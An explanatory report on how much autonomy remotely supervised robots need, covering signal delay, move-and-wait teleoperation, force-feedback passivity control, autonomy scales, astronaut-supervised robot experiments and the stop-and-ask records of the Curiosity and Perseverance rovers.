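# How much autonomy and general intelligence remote robots need under human supervision

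## What does it mean to supervise a robot from a distance?

Remote supervision means directing a robot in a place the supervisor cannot directly see or reach. People use robots this way on the seabed, in orbit, on other planets and at sites on Earth too dangerous to enter. The supervisor learns what is happening after a delay, through a few cameras and sensors, and the robot has to cope by itself in the meantime.

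A robot supervised from a distance could, for example, prepare a landing pad on the Moon. Without a pad, a landing rocket blasts lunar soil outward at very high speed. *Telerobotic Operations with Time Delay, Results from the ISECG GAP Assesment Team* (Wedler, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2018), a review for a working group of the space agencies, lists landing pads among the construction jobs that robots could do before astronauts arrive. NASA's *Lunar Surface Technology* lists pads and roads, along with power and water, as foundations of the agency's planned Moon Base at the lunar south pole. Early hardware exists. *Lunar Site Preparation Technology Development from ASPECT* describes a rover with a grader for rocks and soil, a compactor and software that plans the tasks.

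Suppose a machine of this sort is levelling a strip when its blade hits a stone that isn't on the map. If the stone is loose, a push will clear it, but if it is the tip of a buried boulder, a push may bend the blade. A builder on site could find out which it is by kicking it. The machine could drive round the stone, but that would leave a hole in the pad.

### From steering to setting goals

Wedler and colleagues sort the ways of commanding a remote robot by what the person sends and what the robot works out for itself. Applied to the stone, their modes look like this:

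| Control mode | What the person sends | What happens at the stone |
|---|---|---|
| Haptic telepresence | Continuous hand movements, with touch and detailed video coming back | The operator feels the blade catch and eases off |
| Telemanipulation or teledriving | Continuous hand movements, with telemetry coming back | The operator sees the stone on a screen and steers |
| Scripted control | A list of motions and forces | The blade follows the script until a limit stops it |
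| Supervisory control | A task, such as "level this strip" | The robot breaks the task into steps and reports that one has failed |
| Autonomous decision-making | A goal, such as "build the pad" | The robot picks a remedy and carries on |

Telepresence and teledriving are forms of teleoperation, in which a person directly steers the robot's movements from a distance. The National Research Council's *State of the Art in Robotics* (2005) explains that teleoperation relies on the operator's perception and reasoning, so the robot needs very little autonomy. But the communication link must carry enough information quickly enough for the operator to react.

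Under supervised autonomy, a person sets tasks and approves plans, and the robot carries them out with its own sensing and control. The National Research Council uses the term for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. People on Earth chose a rock, the rovers found a safe path to it, and when something unexpected happened the rovers could stop and wait for new commands. Astronauts on the International Space Station tried the same arrangement in 2017 and 2018 with Rollin' Justin, a humanoid robot in a German laboratory. Robohub's *How do we control robots on the moon* describes that experiment and then raises the question of what happens when a task comes up that the programmers did not foresee. A remote supervisor cannot walk over to the robot, as a supervisor in a factory can.

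The last row of the table is full autonomy, where the robot receives a goal and has to overcome problems in planning and execution without help.

Engineers can also blend the modes within a single movement. Dinc, Heidersberger and colleagues (2026), in *Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly*, built a system in which a robot arm learns to pick up an aluminium rail and press it into clips on a mock lunar lander. The arm runs the learned skill alone until the operator moves a hand controller. From then on its velocity is a weighted sum, v = (1 − α) × v(robot) + α × v(operator), where α rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 as the operator's input gets stronger. If the skill fails outright, the operator takes over by direct teleoperation. Signals took only 21 milliseconds to make the round trip between the two laboratories, so the team added delay to match the three seconds of a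 lunar link.

### Delay and silence

The round-trip delay, the time from sending a command to seeing its effect, strongly influences which of these modes will work. On the seabed, the delay depends on whether the vehicle has a cable. A signal crosses a few kilometres of cable in a tiny fraction of a second, so the operator of a tethered vehicle can steer it almost in real time. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so a vehicle without a tether has to use sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second. At a range of two kilometres, the round trip takes 2.7 seconds, about as long as a radio signal takes to travel to the Moon and back.

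*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives round-trip light times of a few milliseconds to low Earth orbit, 0.24 seconds to geostationary orbit and 2.56 seconds to the Moon. These are physical minimums, and working links are slower. When ground controllers began operating the space station's large arm in 2005, the delay varied from about 3 to 10 seconds, according to Fong, Rochlis Zumbado and colleagues (2013) in *Space Telerobotics*. The station orbits only about 400 kilometres up, so nearly all of that delay came from processing and routing.

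The same overhead applies at the Moon. Dinc and colleagues put the practical range of delays at about 3 to 10 seconds. The upper figure comes from VIPER, a rover NASA designed to look for ice near the lunar south pole. NASA's planners have treated delays of this size as normal. In *Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies*, Litaker, Beaton and colleagues (2025) had people drive a simulated lunar vehicle at delays of 0, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. Operators can still steer at such delays, often by making a short move and waiting to see the result.

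Nobody on Earth can steer a Mars rover in real time. NASA's *VIPER Lunar Operations* gives a delay of 10 to 20 minutes between sending a command to Mars and seeing its result, while a slide in NASA's *Telerobotic Operations* gives 20 to 40. Part of the difference arises because the distance between Earth and Mars varies about sevenfold, so light takes from 6 to 45 minutes to make the round trip. The round trip takes at least 70 minutes for Jupiter, more than two hours for Saturn, and about eight hours for Neptune.

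Light time is still often the smaller part of the wait. What counts for a stopped robot is its response time, which runs from the stop to the moment it resumes work and includes signal delay, waiting for contact and human thought. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, worked through the sum for a repair robot at a simulated outpost near the Moon's south pole. A signal needs 1.27 seconds to reach Earth. They added 3 seconds each way for relay and ground processing, and 300 seconds for a flight controller to review the request:

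2 × (1.27 + 3) + 300 ≈ 308.5 seconds

That is about five minutes, nearly all of it human thinking time. But on the chosen date, Earth sets for the robot 925 seconds after work begins and does not rise again for 13.4 days. A robot that runs into trouble in the first ten minutes gets an answer five minutes later, but if the trouble comes at twelve minutes, it waits almost two weeks, about 3,700 times as long, even though light takes the same time to reach Earth.

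The VIPER lunar rover is designed to communicate with Earth directly, without a relay satellite, so it loses contact for two full weeks each month when Earth drops out of view. Before each of these periods, it has to reach a "safe haven", a spot high enough to get some sunlight, because it cannot survive more than 50 hours of continuous darkness. Relay satellites could prevent much of this loss of contact at the Moon.

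For Mars rovers, the daily command cycle matters more than the signal delay. Wedler and colleagues describe operators who send a batch of commands, typically for one day, and study the results before sending the next. A rover that stops in the morning may sit idle for the rest of the day, even when Mars is close. The Sun also occasionally comes between Earth and Mars and interrupts the radio link. ECSS (2025), the European body for space standards, recommends that a deep-space craft be able to survive in safe mode, without contact, for the longest such interruption plus ten days.

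The supervisor's view is incomplete as well as delayed. NASA (2022) lists VIPER's link at 256 kilobits per second down to Earth and 2 kilobits per second up. At the downlink rate, a one-megabyte picture takes about half a minute to arrive, several times the round-trip delay. The supervisor may therefore have to judge the stone from one compressed image of its top.

### Two scales of autonomy

A robot's level of autonomy is how much of its sensing, deciding and acting it does without a person's approval. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which grades how a person and a computer share a decision on ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later reworded the levels in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In that version, the person does everything without help at level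 1. The computer offers a full set of alternatives at level 2, narrows the choice at level 3 and suggests a single action at level 4. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, at level 6 it acts unless the person objects in time, at level 7 it acts and then reports, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the levels were an answer to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. They were never a guide to design, but they help describe the pad-building robot, which moves up and down the scale during a shift. It works near level 7 on open ground and drops to level 5 or below at the stone.

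ECSS grades spacecraft by how much the ground must spell out in advance:

- **E1:** the ground controls normal operations in real time, and the craft stores only some commands for safety.
- **E2:** the craft runs a schedule of operations that the ground has planned.
- **E3:** the craft responds to events, using procedures stored on board.
- **E4:** the craft works towards goals and replans its mission when it has to.

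An E3 robot can deal with the stone if somebody has written a procedure for stones, while an E4 robot could plan a way around a stone that nobody had anticipated.

A robot can rank differently on the two scales. One that draws up its own plans but submits each for approval is E4 in planning and level 5 in authority to act. In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues found that "level of autonomy" can also refer to how complex the robot's commands are, how many of its subsystems run themselves, when it may override a person, or how long it works alone. In that last sense, a rover that can work alone for a year is more autonomous than one that can do so for a day, even if both do the same simple job.

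### Autonomy without intelligence, and the reverse

None of these measures indicates a machine's general intelligence, which is the ability to handle many kinds of unfamiliar problems rather than a fixed set of foreseen ones. A machine can have a great deal of autonomy without any general intelligence. Dorais and colleagues give the example of a household thermostat, which runs the heating all winter without anyone intervening.

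AEGIS is a more impressive case of the same thing. This software could only choose what the Opportunity rover would look at next on Mars. Fong and colleagues report that it analysed images on board, selected promising science targets and arranged further pictures of them without human intervention.

NASA has used Claude, a general-purpose AI model from Anthropic that can write software and discuss geology, to help plan work for the rover Perseverance. According to *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026), the planning took place on Earth, and the plan was checked against a digital twin (a software copy of the rover and its surroundings) before it was sent to Mars for the rover to execute. Claude had no freedom to act, although it is far more capable than AEGIS, a narrow program that acted alone. This makes sense because a bad drive can lose the rover, whereas a poor choice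 by AEGIS wastes a few pictures.

A robot's permission to act can even vary from one action to the next while the intelligence behind it stays the same. In Huang and colleagues' simulated outpost, a foundation model (an AI model trained on broad data and reused for many tasks) plans the repairs. The robot may reset a tripped breaker on the model's suggestion because a failed reset only wastes time. Removing a module from a live power unit permanently ruins the connector, so that step needs approval from Earth.

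The pad builder could therefore become more autonomous without becoming more intelligent. Its engineers could add a rule that makes it lift the blade, back up and try once from the side when the load passes a set limit. The robot would then deal with more stones by itself without understanding them any better.

### Asking instead of reasoning

Under a stop-and-ask rule, a robot halts when it is unsure or something goes wrong, and waits for a person's instruction. Wedler and colleagues recommend this as a safety measure for when the onboard software cannot find a way to achieve the desired result within limits that engineers have validated. Dorais and colleagues argue that a system that can call on a human is also simpler to design than a fully autonomous rover, which needs much of its development time and computing power for the many situations it is unlikely ever to meet.

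That argument supports only the conclusion that asking saves work, and it came from a study of crewed Mars missions, where the helper could be an astronaut on the same planet. The stronger claim tested here is that stop-and-ask can replace human-level reasoning on board, meaning the ability to diagnose and solve a new problem about as well as a competent person on the spot. The robot at the stone would only have to stop pushing, stay put and send pictures, and people on Earth would do the reasoning.

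The claim needs five conditions to hold together:

1. The robot notices trouble in time, before it has done damage that nobody can undo.
2. It can wait safely for as long as the answer takes to come.
3. A distant person can work out the answer from what the robot is able to send.
4. The robot can carry the answer out with the tools and skills it has.
5. Requests are rare enough for the project to afford the lost time and the people who respond.

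## How far can people steer a robot directly when signals are delayed?

Signal delay makes it slower and riskier than it sounds for a supervisor to take the controls and work the pad builder's blade past the stone. This would otherwise be the simplest response when the robot stops there and signals for help.

### Move and wait

People who operate a robot arm with a signal delay tend to use a method called move-and-wait without being told to. They make a short move, stop until they see the result, and only then make the next one. Most operators began doing this spontaneously in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965), which put a delay between a control handle and a remote manipulator.

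Ferrell's device could only move in two directions and grip. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with an arm that could copy the full range of an operator's hand movements. One tape machine recorded the video picture and a second played it back 3.5 seconds later, the time the tape took to travel between them. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and lowered a plate over a peg in 360 trials, half of them with the delay.

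All three students adopted move-and-wait. They carried objects across the table in a few large moves, but lining up a block took many small ones, each with its own wait, so delay slowed the most precise parts of the job most. Holding still during the waits was also difficult, because breathing alone could shift the handle enough to spoil an alignment. The students felt nothing through the handle, so they sometimes pressed the jaws into the table so hard that the arm could not move sideways, and took several cycles to correct it.

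Both researchers found that completion time grows in step with the number of waits. In its simplest form, a job of N moves, each lasting m seconds, with a round-trip delay of d seconds, takes

T = N × (m + d)

Suppose the supervisor needs 40 moves of 2 seconds each to get the blade round the stone, and never pauses to think.

| Link | Wait after each move | Time for 40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | None | 80 seconds |
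| Fast lunar link | 3 seconds | 200 seconds |
| Slow lunar link | 10 seconds | 480 seconds |
| Mars, with a link that never closes | 20 minutes | About 13 hours |
| Mars, with one exchange a day | Until the next day | 40 days |

On the Moon, then, direct steering is slow but usable. On Mars it is hopeless, even with a link that never closes.

A robot that can do more by itself needs fewer exchanges with its operator. If it can carry out "go round the stone on the left" by itself, one exchange replaces 40, which saves about six and a half minutes on the slow lunar link and 39 days on the daily schedule. This is supervised autonomy, in which a person still decides which way the robot should go.

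The formula also assumes that nothing changes during the wait. That is true of a block on a table, but a robot sliding down a loose slope keeps moving, and a supervisor on a delayed link can't stop it in time. *Forming Human-Robot Teams Across Time and Space* (Hambuchen, Burridge and colleagues, 2012) concludes that a robot must keep itself safe for at least as long as a signal takes to make the round trip.

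Hambuchen and colleagues, working on NASA robots, sort methods of control by delay. Manual steering works when the delay is below 2 seconds, and robots usually need full autonomy when it is above 10 seconds. In between, a person can still work with the robot in real time if it can do some things alone. For this middle range, they built a display that simulates where the robot will be once it has finished every command already sent. The supervisor tries out the next command from that predicted position and adds it to a queue, so the robot always has something to do. This removes much of the waiting, but the prediction can be wrong if the simulation leaves something out. For example, if a stone blocks the robot but is missing from the map, the display will show the robot driving past the stone when it has actually stopped.

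### Feeling the contact too late

Force feedback can make things worse when signals are delayed, even though it is an obvious remedy for jaws jammed against a table. It lets the operator feel the contact through a handle that pushes back.

If an operator presses a rail into a clip over a link with a three-second round trip, the arm touches the clip 1.5 seconds after the operator's hand moves, and the contact force reaches the handle 1.5 seconds after that. By then the hand has moved too far forward, so the force is strong and pushes it back. The arm copies this backward movement 1.5 seconds later, while the earlier force is still arriving at the handle. If that force reaches a hand that is already moving backward, it speeds the hand up instead of resisting it. The link has then added energy that came from neither the operator nor the clip, and the back-and-forth movement can grow. Dinc and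 colleagues describe the result as a buzzing or bouncing of the arm's end, which can damage whatever it touches.

Engineers call a component passive if it never gives out more energy than it has taken in. A spring is passive, and a motor is not. The time domain passivity approach forces a delayed link to behave passively by keeping an energy account at each end. Robohub explains the version that its developers used in ANALOG-1, an experiment on the International Space Station in 2019:

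1. The operator's computer multiplies the force on the handle by the handle's velocity, which gives the power going in, and adds this up over time to get the energy supplied so far.
2. It sends this total to the robot along with each velocity command.
3. The robot's computer measures the force at the arm and keeps a total of the energy the arm has passed to its surroundings.
4. If the next movement would take the arm's total above the operator's, the computer reduces the velocity.
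5. The same rule runs in the other direction. The operator's computer weakens the force on the handle so that the hand never receives more energy than the robot measured at the far end.

With a one-way delay of τ, the rule at the robot is

E(out at robot, t) ≤ E(in at operator, t − τ), where E = ∫ force × velocity dt

Suppose the operator's total is 2 joules and the arm has already delivered 1.9. If the arm is pressing with 20 newtons at 0.1 metres per second, it delivers 2 joules every second, so the remaining 0.1 joule lasts a twentieth of a second. The arm then has to slow down until a message arrives showing that the operator has put in more.

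ANALOG-1 showed that direct control can work at longer delays than earlier research had considered feasible. *Time-delayed operation of a telerobot via geosynchronous relay*, which describes research at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had judged direct control with force feedback infeasible at delays of half a second to two seconds. In ANALOG-1, the astronaut Luca Parmitano drove a rover in a Dutch aircraft hangar from orbit, with delays of up to a second. He picked up rocks with the rover's arm while feeling forces in all six directions of movement and rotation, and completed every sampling task.

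The method limits the harm caused by late information, but the operator still learns about the contact late. A three-second delay is a serious handicap even if the arm never shakes.

### A lunar assembly system with a person in reserve

Dinc and colleagues designed their system, built in Vienna and Luxembourg, to cope with delayed signals. Its robot arm works alone until a person intervenes.

The team first taught the robot four skills in a laboratory with no signal delay: picking up the rail, lifting it clear of the ground, placing it against the mock lander and pressing it into the clips. They steered the robot through each skill five times. From these demonstrations, the software learns a typical path and the forces that go with it, both measured relative to the objects, so the skill still applies if the rail lies somewhere else. A control program then runs the four skills in order at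 the remote site, across the three-second delay.

The operator can correct a skill while it is running, through the weighted sum of robot and operator velocities described earlier. If the skill is moving the rail forward at 4 centimetres per second, the operator pushes left at the same speed, and the operator's weight α is 0.5, the rail moves forward at 2 centimetres per second and left at 2. The operator's velocity enters the sum after the delay, so by the time a correction arrives, the arm has moved from where the operator saw it. Because α depends on how fast the operator's hand is moving, holding the hand still returns control to the learned skill. An operator who wants to move and wait therefore needs full direct control. The system provides this as the fallback after a failure and uses passivity control to keep it stable.

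The measurements in the paper concern the parts rather than the whole:

- The team timed the connection and found almost no lost messages at ordinary command rates. At the much faster rates that force feedback uses, losses reached about 2 per cent where the radio signal was weak.
- The robot misjudged the position of objects by up to 1.6 centimetres, even with printed markers on them, because of low light angles, low camera resolution and imperfect calibration. Near the target, it therefore switches to steering by what its wrist camera sees.
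- A program that outlines rocks and craters for the operator takes about 10 milliseconds per image. It missed several of them in the test area, which the team puts down to a difference between the cameras used for training and for the test.

Dinc and colleagues demonstrate the assembly, the takeover and the three-dimensional view of the site, but they don't report how often the four skills succeeded, how often a person had to step in, how long the job took, or how operators performed with and without the aids. They say that performance got worse as the delay grew, and that operators had to slow down because they could not know where the arm had ended up. They plan a trial with human subjects.

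The system shows that engineers can combine learned skills with a human fallback, but not how much help the robot needs. The robot also can't yet stop and ask for help. Software that detects a failure and calls the operator is listed as a possible extension, so for now the operator has to watch for failures.

### Astronauts as supervisors

In the longest series of tests with task-level commands, astronauts on the space station have directed robots on the ground. Three astronauts took part in METERON SUPVIS Justin, the Rollin' Justin experiment mentioned earlier, in August 2017, and a fourth took part in March 2018. Schmaus, Leidner and colleagues describe the set-up, a mock Martian solar farm with three equipment units to look after, in *Continued Advances in Supervised Autonomy User Interface Design for METERON SUPVIS Justin*.

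The robot stored instructions for handling each kind of object. Its software worked out which actions were possible at that moment, and mission control filtered out the irrelevant ones. The astronaut tapped an object in the live video on a tablet and picked an action from a short list. The robot then planned the movement by itself and looked for another way if its first plan was physically impossible. In the first session, the astronauts had it survey the site, plug in a probe and flip switches. In the second, the astronaut also chose some settings, such as the angle of a solar panel, and had the robot clean the panels.

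The astronauts completed every scenario without written step-by-step procedures, including some they had not trained for. This is good evidence that a person can supervise a complicated robot with little preparation. It is weaker evidence about unforeseen problems, because the situations were new only to the astronauts, and programmers had already prepared every command on the tablet.

The astronauts seem to have felt this limit. All of them asked for higher-level commands that set a whole mission goal at once, and for lower-level commands that move the hand or open the gripper directly. Schmaus and colleagues explain that the lower-level commands would let an astronaut handle situations the robot cannot solve alone. Parmitano, who had steered everything by hand in ANALOG-1, asked whether the robot could do more by itself.

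In the next series, Surface Avatar, run by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the European Space Agency (ESA) from 2022 to 2025, astronauts could give a robot a task, steer it with a joystick, or move its arm through a force-feedback handle. *System Architecture and Design Considerations for the Humanoid Robot Rollin' Justin* (Bauer, Köpken and colleagues, 2025) reports a round-trip delay of about 0.8 seconds and a link speed of 4 megabits per second each way. Even the manual modes included some autonomy. To drive Rollin' Justin, the astronaut moved an on-screen virtual copy of it, which responded at once, and the real robot followed, using its own cameras to avoid collisions.

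In the 2023 session, the astronaut Frank Rubio directed three robots. According to DLR (2023), he finished all the tasks, including unloading a lander and installing a seismic sensor, in the two hours available. *Orbiting astronaut oversees robot team* (2023) reports that the test also required removing a stuck pin from the lander, and that Rubio took direct control where necessary.

By the last session, in July 2025, Jonny Kim had four robots and could leave some of them to work on their own. According to ESA's *Human minds, robotic hands*, Spot, a four-legged robot with a gripper, searched for sample containers and brought them to a handover point while Kim worked with Rollin' Justin. When Spot failed to grasp one container, it detected the failure, tried again and succeeded. Later a smaller walking robot, Bert, detected that one of its legs was damaged, and Kim had to retrain its gait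 before it could enter a cave. The organisers had simulated the damage, so they presumably knew it could be fixed.

Bauer and colleagues report that astronauts completed all assigned tasks in the six sessions up to 2024, but they leave a full analysis of the control methods to a later paper. Success on every task the organisers chose cannot show how much autonomy the robots needed. The sessions also provided help that a building site would not. Rollin' Justin used printed markers to locate objects, and the astronaut could message ground control with questions.

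*Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the two kinds of command in a laboratory study. Sixteen people collected rocks with a robot arm in virtual reality. With a joystick, each rock took 47.65 seconds on average. When people only looked at a rock, pressed a button to confirm and left the movement to the robot, it took 18.43 seconds, and they rated the work as much less demanding. But when a rock had to go in an exact spot, people placed it more accurately by controlling the arm manually. The simulator also gave the robot the exact position of everything, so a real robot would probably do worse.

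Signal delay is awkward for lunar construction because people add most in the final, precise part of a movement, which is also where Black found that delay hurts performance most. Pressing a rail into a clip and easing a blade off a buried boulder both require this kind of precision.

Even so, more automation doesn't always mean less work for the operator. Robohub reports that in a 2022 trial on Mount Etna, the former astronaut Thomas Reiter often used automatic rock collection but was less keen on automatic driving, which seemed to take more effort than using a joystick. The developers suspect that trust and on-screen feedback matter too, and they expect autonomy to become more attractive as delays get longer.

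### Moving the operator closer

Another way to deal with delay is to put the operators in orbit around the Moon or Mars, which the space station experiments also rehearsed. *Science on the Lunar Surface Facilitated by Low Latency Telerobotics* (2017) argues for having astronauts operate robots from the Gateway, a station then planned for lunar orbit. Its evidence includes a test in which three astronauts on the space station operated K10, a NASA rover in California, for 11 hours in total. They had an hour of training per session, the rover was busy more than half the time, and every intervention by the crew succeeded.

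At Surface Avatar's delay of 0.8 seconds, the 40 moves round the stone would take 112 seconds, about a minute and a half less than steering from Earth over the fast lunar link and six minutes less than over the slow one. The shorter delay is also within the range where force feedback has worked. These gains would help with delicate repairs, but they seem unlikely to justify a crewed station when the alternative is a patient operator on Earth. At Mars, however, steering from a nearby crewed station instead of from Earth would cut the time for the 40 moves from 40 days to about two minutes.

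Even an operator in orbit is not always in contact with the robot. Schmaus and colleagues describe how cosmonauts in Kontur-2 steered robots on the ground over a direct radio link with a delay of less than 30 milliseconds. Each session lasted only about 8 minutes because the link worked only while the station was in view of the ground antenna. The later experiments used relay satellites, which gave nearly continuous contact but raised the delay to 0.8 seconds. Crews at Mars would face the same choice between a fast link with gaps and a slower one that needs relays. Weightlessness also made the cosmonauts' hand control worse, although cues through the joystick could compensate.

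Robots need some autonomy even when the delay is short. The K10 crew mainly sent the rover sequences of commands and watched it carry them out, while the rover's own hazard detection kept it safe. Astronauts have too little time to steer every movement. Schmaus and colleagues want commanding robots to become a side task for astronauts, who would step in only when a robot meets something it cannot handle.

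One idea is for a crew in Mars orbit to direct robots that build the power supply, habitat and return vehicle on the surface before anyone lands. The crew would have to stay in orbit while the robots worked. Without a crew there, a stone that needed 40 careful nudges could delay work at the site for more than a month.

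## What have planetary rovers had to ask people for?

Mars rovers have worked under a stop-and-ask rule since Spirit and Opportunity landed in 2004. Their records show how often and why a robot stops in unfamiliar terrain, and how much thought it takes to get it moving again.

### Why Curiosity stopped

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has operated the Curiosity rover on Mars since 2012. *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years*, by Rankin, Maimone and colleagues, lists 738 attempted drives up to August 2019. The rover reached its goal in 622 of them and stopped early or never set off in the other 116. It still covered 91.7 per cent of the total distance planned.

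The stops come from fault protection, the onboard rules that halt a machine when a measurement passes a set limit. During a drive, the software checks tilt, suspension angles and other readings eight times a second. If any reading is out of bounds, the rover halts and sets an error flag. With a few exceptions, every later command to move has no effect until people on Earth clear the flag.

Not all of the 116 were calls for help. Planners had predicted 29 of them, including 26 where the drive simply ran out of time, which is the normal end of a drive that is meant to go as far as it can. That leaves 87 unexpected stops, or about one drive in eight. Mobility fault protection, the part that concerns driving itself, accounted for 63 of the 116:

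| What triggered the stop | Drives |
|---|---|
| The suspension flexed further than planned | 13 |
| The wheels slipped too much | 11 |
| Heading, tilt or pitch went outside its limits | 9 |
| The rover found no safe path, or was too close to an obstacle | 8 |
| A wheel or steering motor stalled or drew too much current | 8 |
| Visual tracking of the ground failed too often | 5 |
| A command took too long, or the rover made too little progress | 5 |
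| The rover was about to leave its permitted corridor | 2 |
| An earlier drive had already failed | 2 |

Many of these limits are meant to stop the rover when a drive differs from what planners expected, even if the rover isn't in danger. Before a drive, planners simulate the rover on a three-dimensional model of the terrain and set its limits a little beyond the most extreme angles in the simulation. On sol 472 (a sol is a Martian day, about 40 minutes longer than ours), they expected a tilt of at most 8 degrees and set the limit at 12. Curiosity stopped at 12.3 degrees, far below its usual limit of 30. It was probably in little danger, but the ground did not match the model. The rover only had to compare two numbers to detect the mismatch, and people could then look at the pictures and work out what was different.

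Operators cleared 81 per cent of the error states within a sol or two, so most stops can't have needed a long investigation. But their first answer was sometimes wrong. On sol 2086, Curiosity stopped on an 18-degree slope because its wheels were slipping by 65 per cent, meaning that about two-thirds of their turning produced no movement. The team raised the slip limit to 90 per cent and sent the rover forward again. It made no progress and dragged a rock backwards with one wheel, but the higher limit stopped it at 98.7 per cent slip, before it could do much harm. On sol 2089 the team backed it up by a metre and tried another route, which worked.

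Wheel damage, one of Curiosity's most serious problems, never triggered a stop because no onboard rule checked for it. The team discovered the damage around sol 490. Tests on Earth showed that driving backwards put less force on the wheels, so operators drove mostly in reverse for about four months. But the wheels wore just as fast, because driving backwards required more turning on the spot. Engineers eventually wrote software that adjusts the speed of each wheel to the terrain.

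### Driving round obstacles instead of stopping

Perseverance, which landed in 2021, can either stop at an obstacle or steer round it, depending on the drive mode that planners choose. Maimone, Verma and colleagues, in *Roving on the Edge*, give the distance covered in each mode up to 11 December 2025:

| Drive mode | What the rover does at an obstacle | Distance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
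| AVOID_ALL | Steers round it | 31,857 m | 75.28% |
| GUARDED | Stops and waits for people | 257 m | 0.61% |
| UNGUARDED | Follows the path sent from Earth, whatever its own map shows | 9,911 m | 23.42% |

GUARDED is the simplest form of stop-and-ask, and planners rarely use it. It uses the same cameras and terrain map as AVOID_ALL. The only difference is that in AVOID_ALL the software also looks for a way around obstacles.

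Verma, Maimone and colleagues, in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, explain how this software, AutoNav, assesses a possible step of about a metre. It first looks up how much the rover is likely to slip at that tilt, which gives an area where each wheel could end up. It then checks whether, anywhere in those areas, a wheel could drop too far or the rover's belly could come too close to the ground. If no acceptable path is left, the rover stops and waits, as it would in GUARDED mode.

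Maimone and colleagues also state that Perseverance has done over 90 per cent of its driving autonomously. Verma and colleagues explain that this figure is higher than the 75 per cent in AVOID_ALL because it also counts GUARDED driving and the part of UNGUARDED driving where the rover maps the terrain but does not act on the map. In September 2024 the three categories made up 75.08, 0.61 and 15.31 per cent of the distance, or 91 per cent together. The 75 per cent figure better indicates how many requests the software removed, because mapping the terrain does not spare people any decisions if the rover does not use the map.

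Even 75 per cent is a big change from Spirit and Opportunity, which used AutoNav for about 5 per cent of their driving, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). NASA (2026) announced that, in October 2026, Perseverance passed Opportunity's record for the longest distance driven on another world. It took five and a half years to cover what Opportunity had covered in almost 15, partly because it has a second computer that processes images while the wheels are turning. AVOID_ALL drives average 93 metres an hour and UNGUARDED ones 82, so steering round obstacles does not slow the rover down.

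People still spot some hazards for the rover. NASA says AutoNav is very good at detecting large rocks and steep slopes but does not detect sand, so planners mark sandy areas on the rover's map as keep-out zones. Sand can end a rover's travels, as it did Spirit's in 2009.

In March 2024, Perseverance entered steeper and rockier ground, and several drives ended because its AutoNav software could not find a path. For two months, people planned each drive only as far as they could safely see in the rover's pictures. Those drives averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 metres for drives with AutoNav.

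Meanwhile, a team of planners and software developers found that the settings were too cautious for this terrain. They raised the steepest tilt AutoNav could plan for from 16 degrees to 20, and later to 24 after running thousands of simulated drives. They also reduced the required clearance under the belly from 25 centimetres to 20, after confirming that the rover didn't need the extra margin. They kept a separate rule that halts the rover at a tilt of 25 degrees. With the new settings, the rover no longer stopped for lack of a path in the following weeks, but four of the next five drives ended early because the wheels slipped too much.

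AutoNav could search for a path within its limits but could not judge whether those limits made sense. People made that judgment once, and the software could then apply the limits on every drive.

### Finding its own position

Until 2026, Perseverance also depended on people to tell it where it was. Mars has no satellite navigation, so the rover uses visual odometry, which compares pictures taken before and after a short move to measure how far it has gone. Small errors add up, and on a long drive its estimated position can be off by as much as 35 metres, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026).

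According to Verma and colleagues, the rover stops because its software enlarges every hazard on its map to allow for uncertainty in the rover's position. If the rover could be 10 metres from its estimated position, it has to keep an extra 10 metres away from every marked patch of sand. As the uncertainty grows, the forbidden areas spread until no path is left, even if the real ground ahead is clear. The rover then had to send a panorama to Earth, where mapping experts matched it with pictures taken from orbit and sent back the correct position, which could take a day or more.

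Mars Global Localization, which Perseverance first used in regular operations on 2 February 2026, does the matching on board:

1. The rover stops and takes five pairs of pictures of its surroundings.
2. The software converts them into a view from above.
3. It finds the place where this view best fits an orbital map that people have uploaded in advance.
4. It corrects the rover's position and reduces the uncertainty, so the forbidden areas on the map shrink again.

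The calculation takes about two minutes and is accurate to about 25 centimetres. JPL engineers tested it on data from 264 earlier stops, and it found the right place every time. That is strong evidence, but it can't rule out an error rate of around 1 per cent.

The program runs on a commercial processor that Perseverance originally used to communicate with its helicopter, Ingenuity. The processor's memory isn't hardened against radiation, and some of its cells have become unreliable, so a stored 1 can turn into a 0 within seconds. Maimone and colleagues noticed the problem when repeated runs on identical data gave positions that differed by less than a millimetre. They wrote software to keep the program from using the known bad cells. The rover also runs the calculation more than once and accepts an answer only if two runs agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. On 2 February the first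 run failed because of a memory error, but the next two gave identical results, which the rover accepted.

Repeated runs protect against random memory faults, but they would not catch a wrong match that came out the same way each time. The rover depends on the quality of the matching method to avoid such errors.

This request suited a narrow program unusually well because the question is the same at every stop, and engineers already had hundreds of human answers to test the software against.

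### A slope with nothing to track

Visual odometry has succeeded in 99.83 per cent of Perseverance's attempts, but 42 per cent of its failures up to December 2025 happened on 75 metres of one slope. The slope was so featureless that the software had almost nothing to track, and it failed 34 times as the rover crossed in late November and early December 2024.

Without visual odometry, a rover can't detect whether its wheels are moving it forward or digging into the ground, so a standard rule halts the drive if visual odometry fails too many times. That rule ended the first two drives on the slope. For the third, Maimone and colleagues report, planners turned the rule off and required visual odometry to succeed only once every 20 metres.

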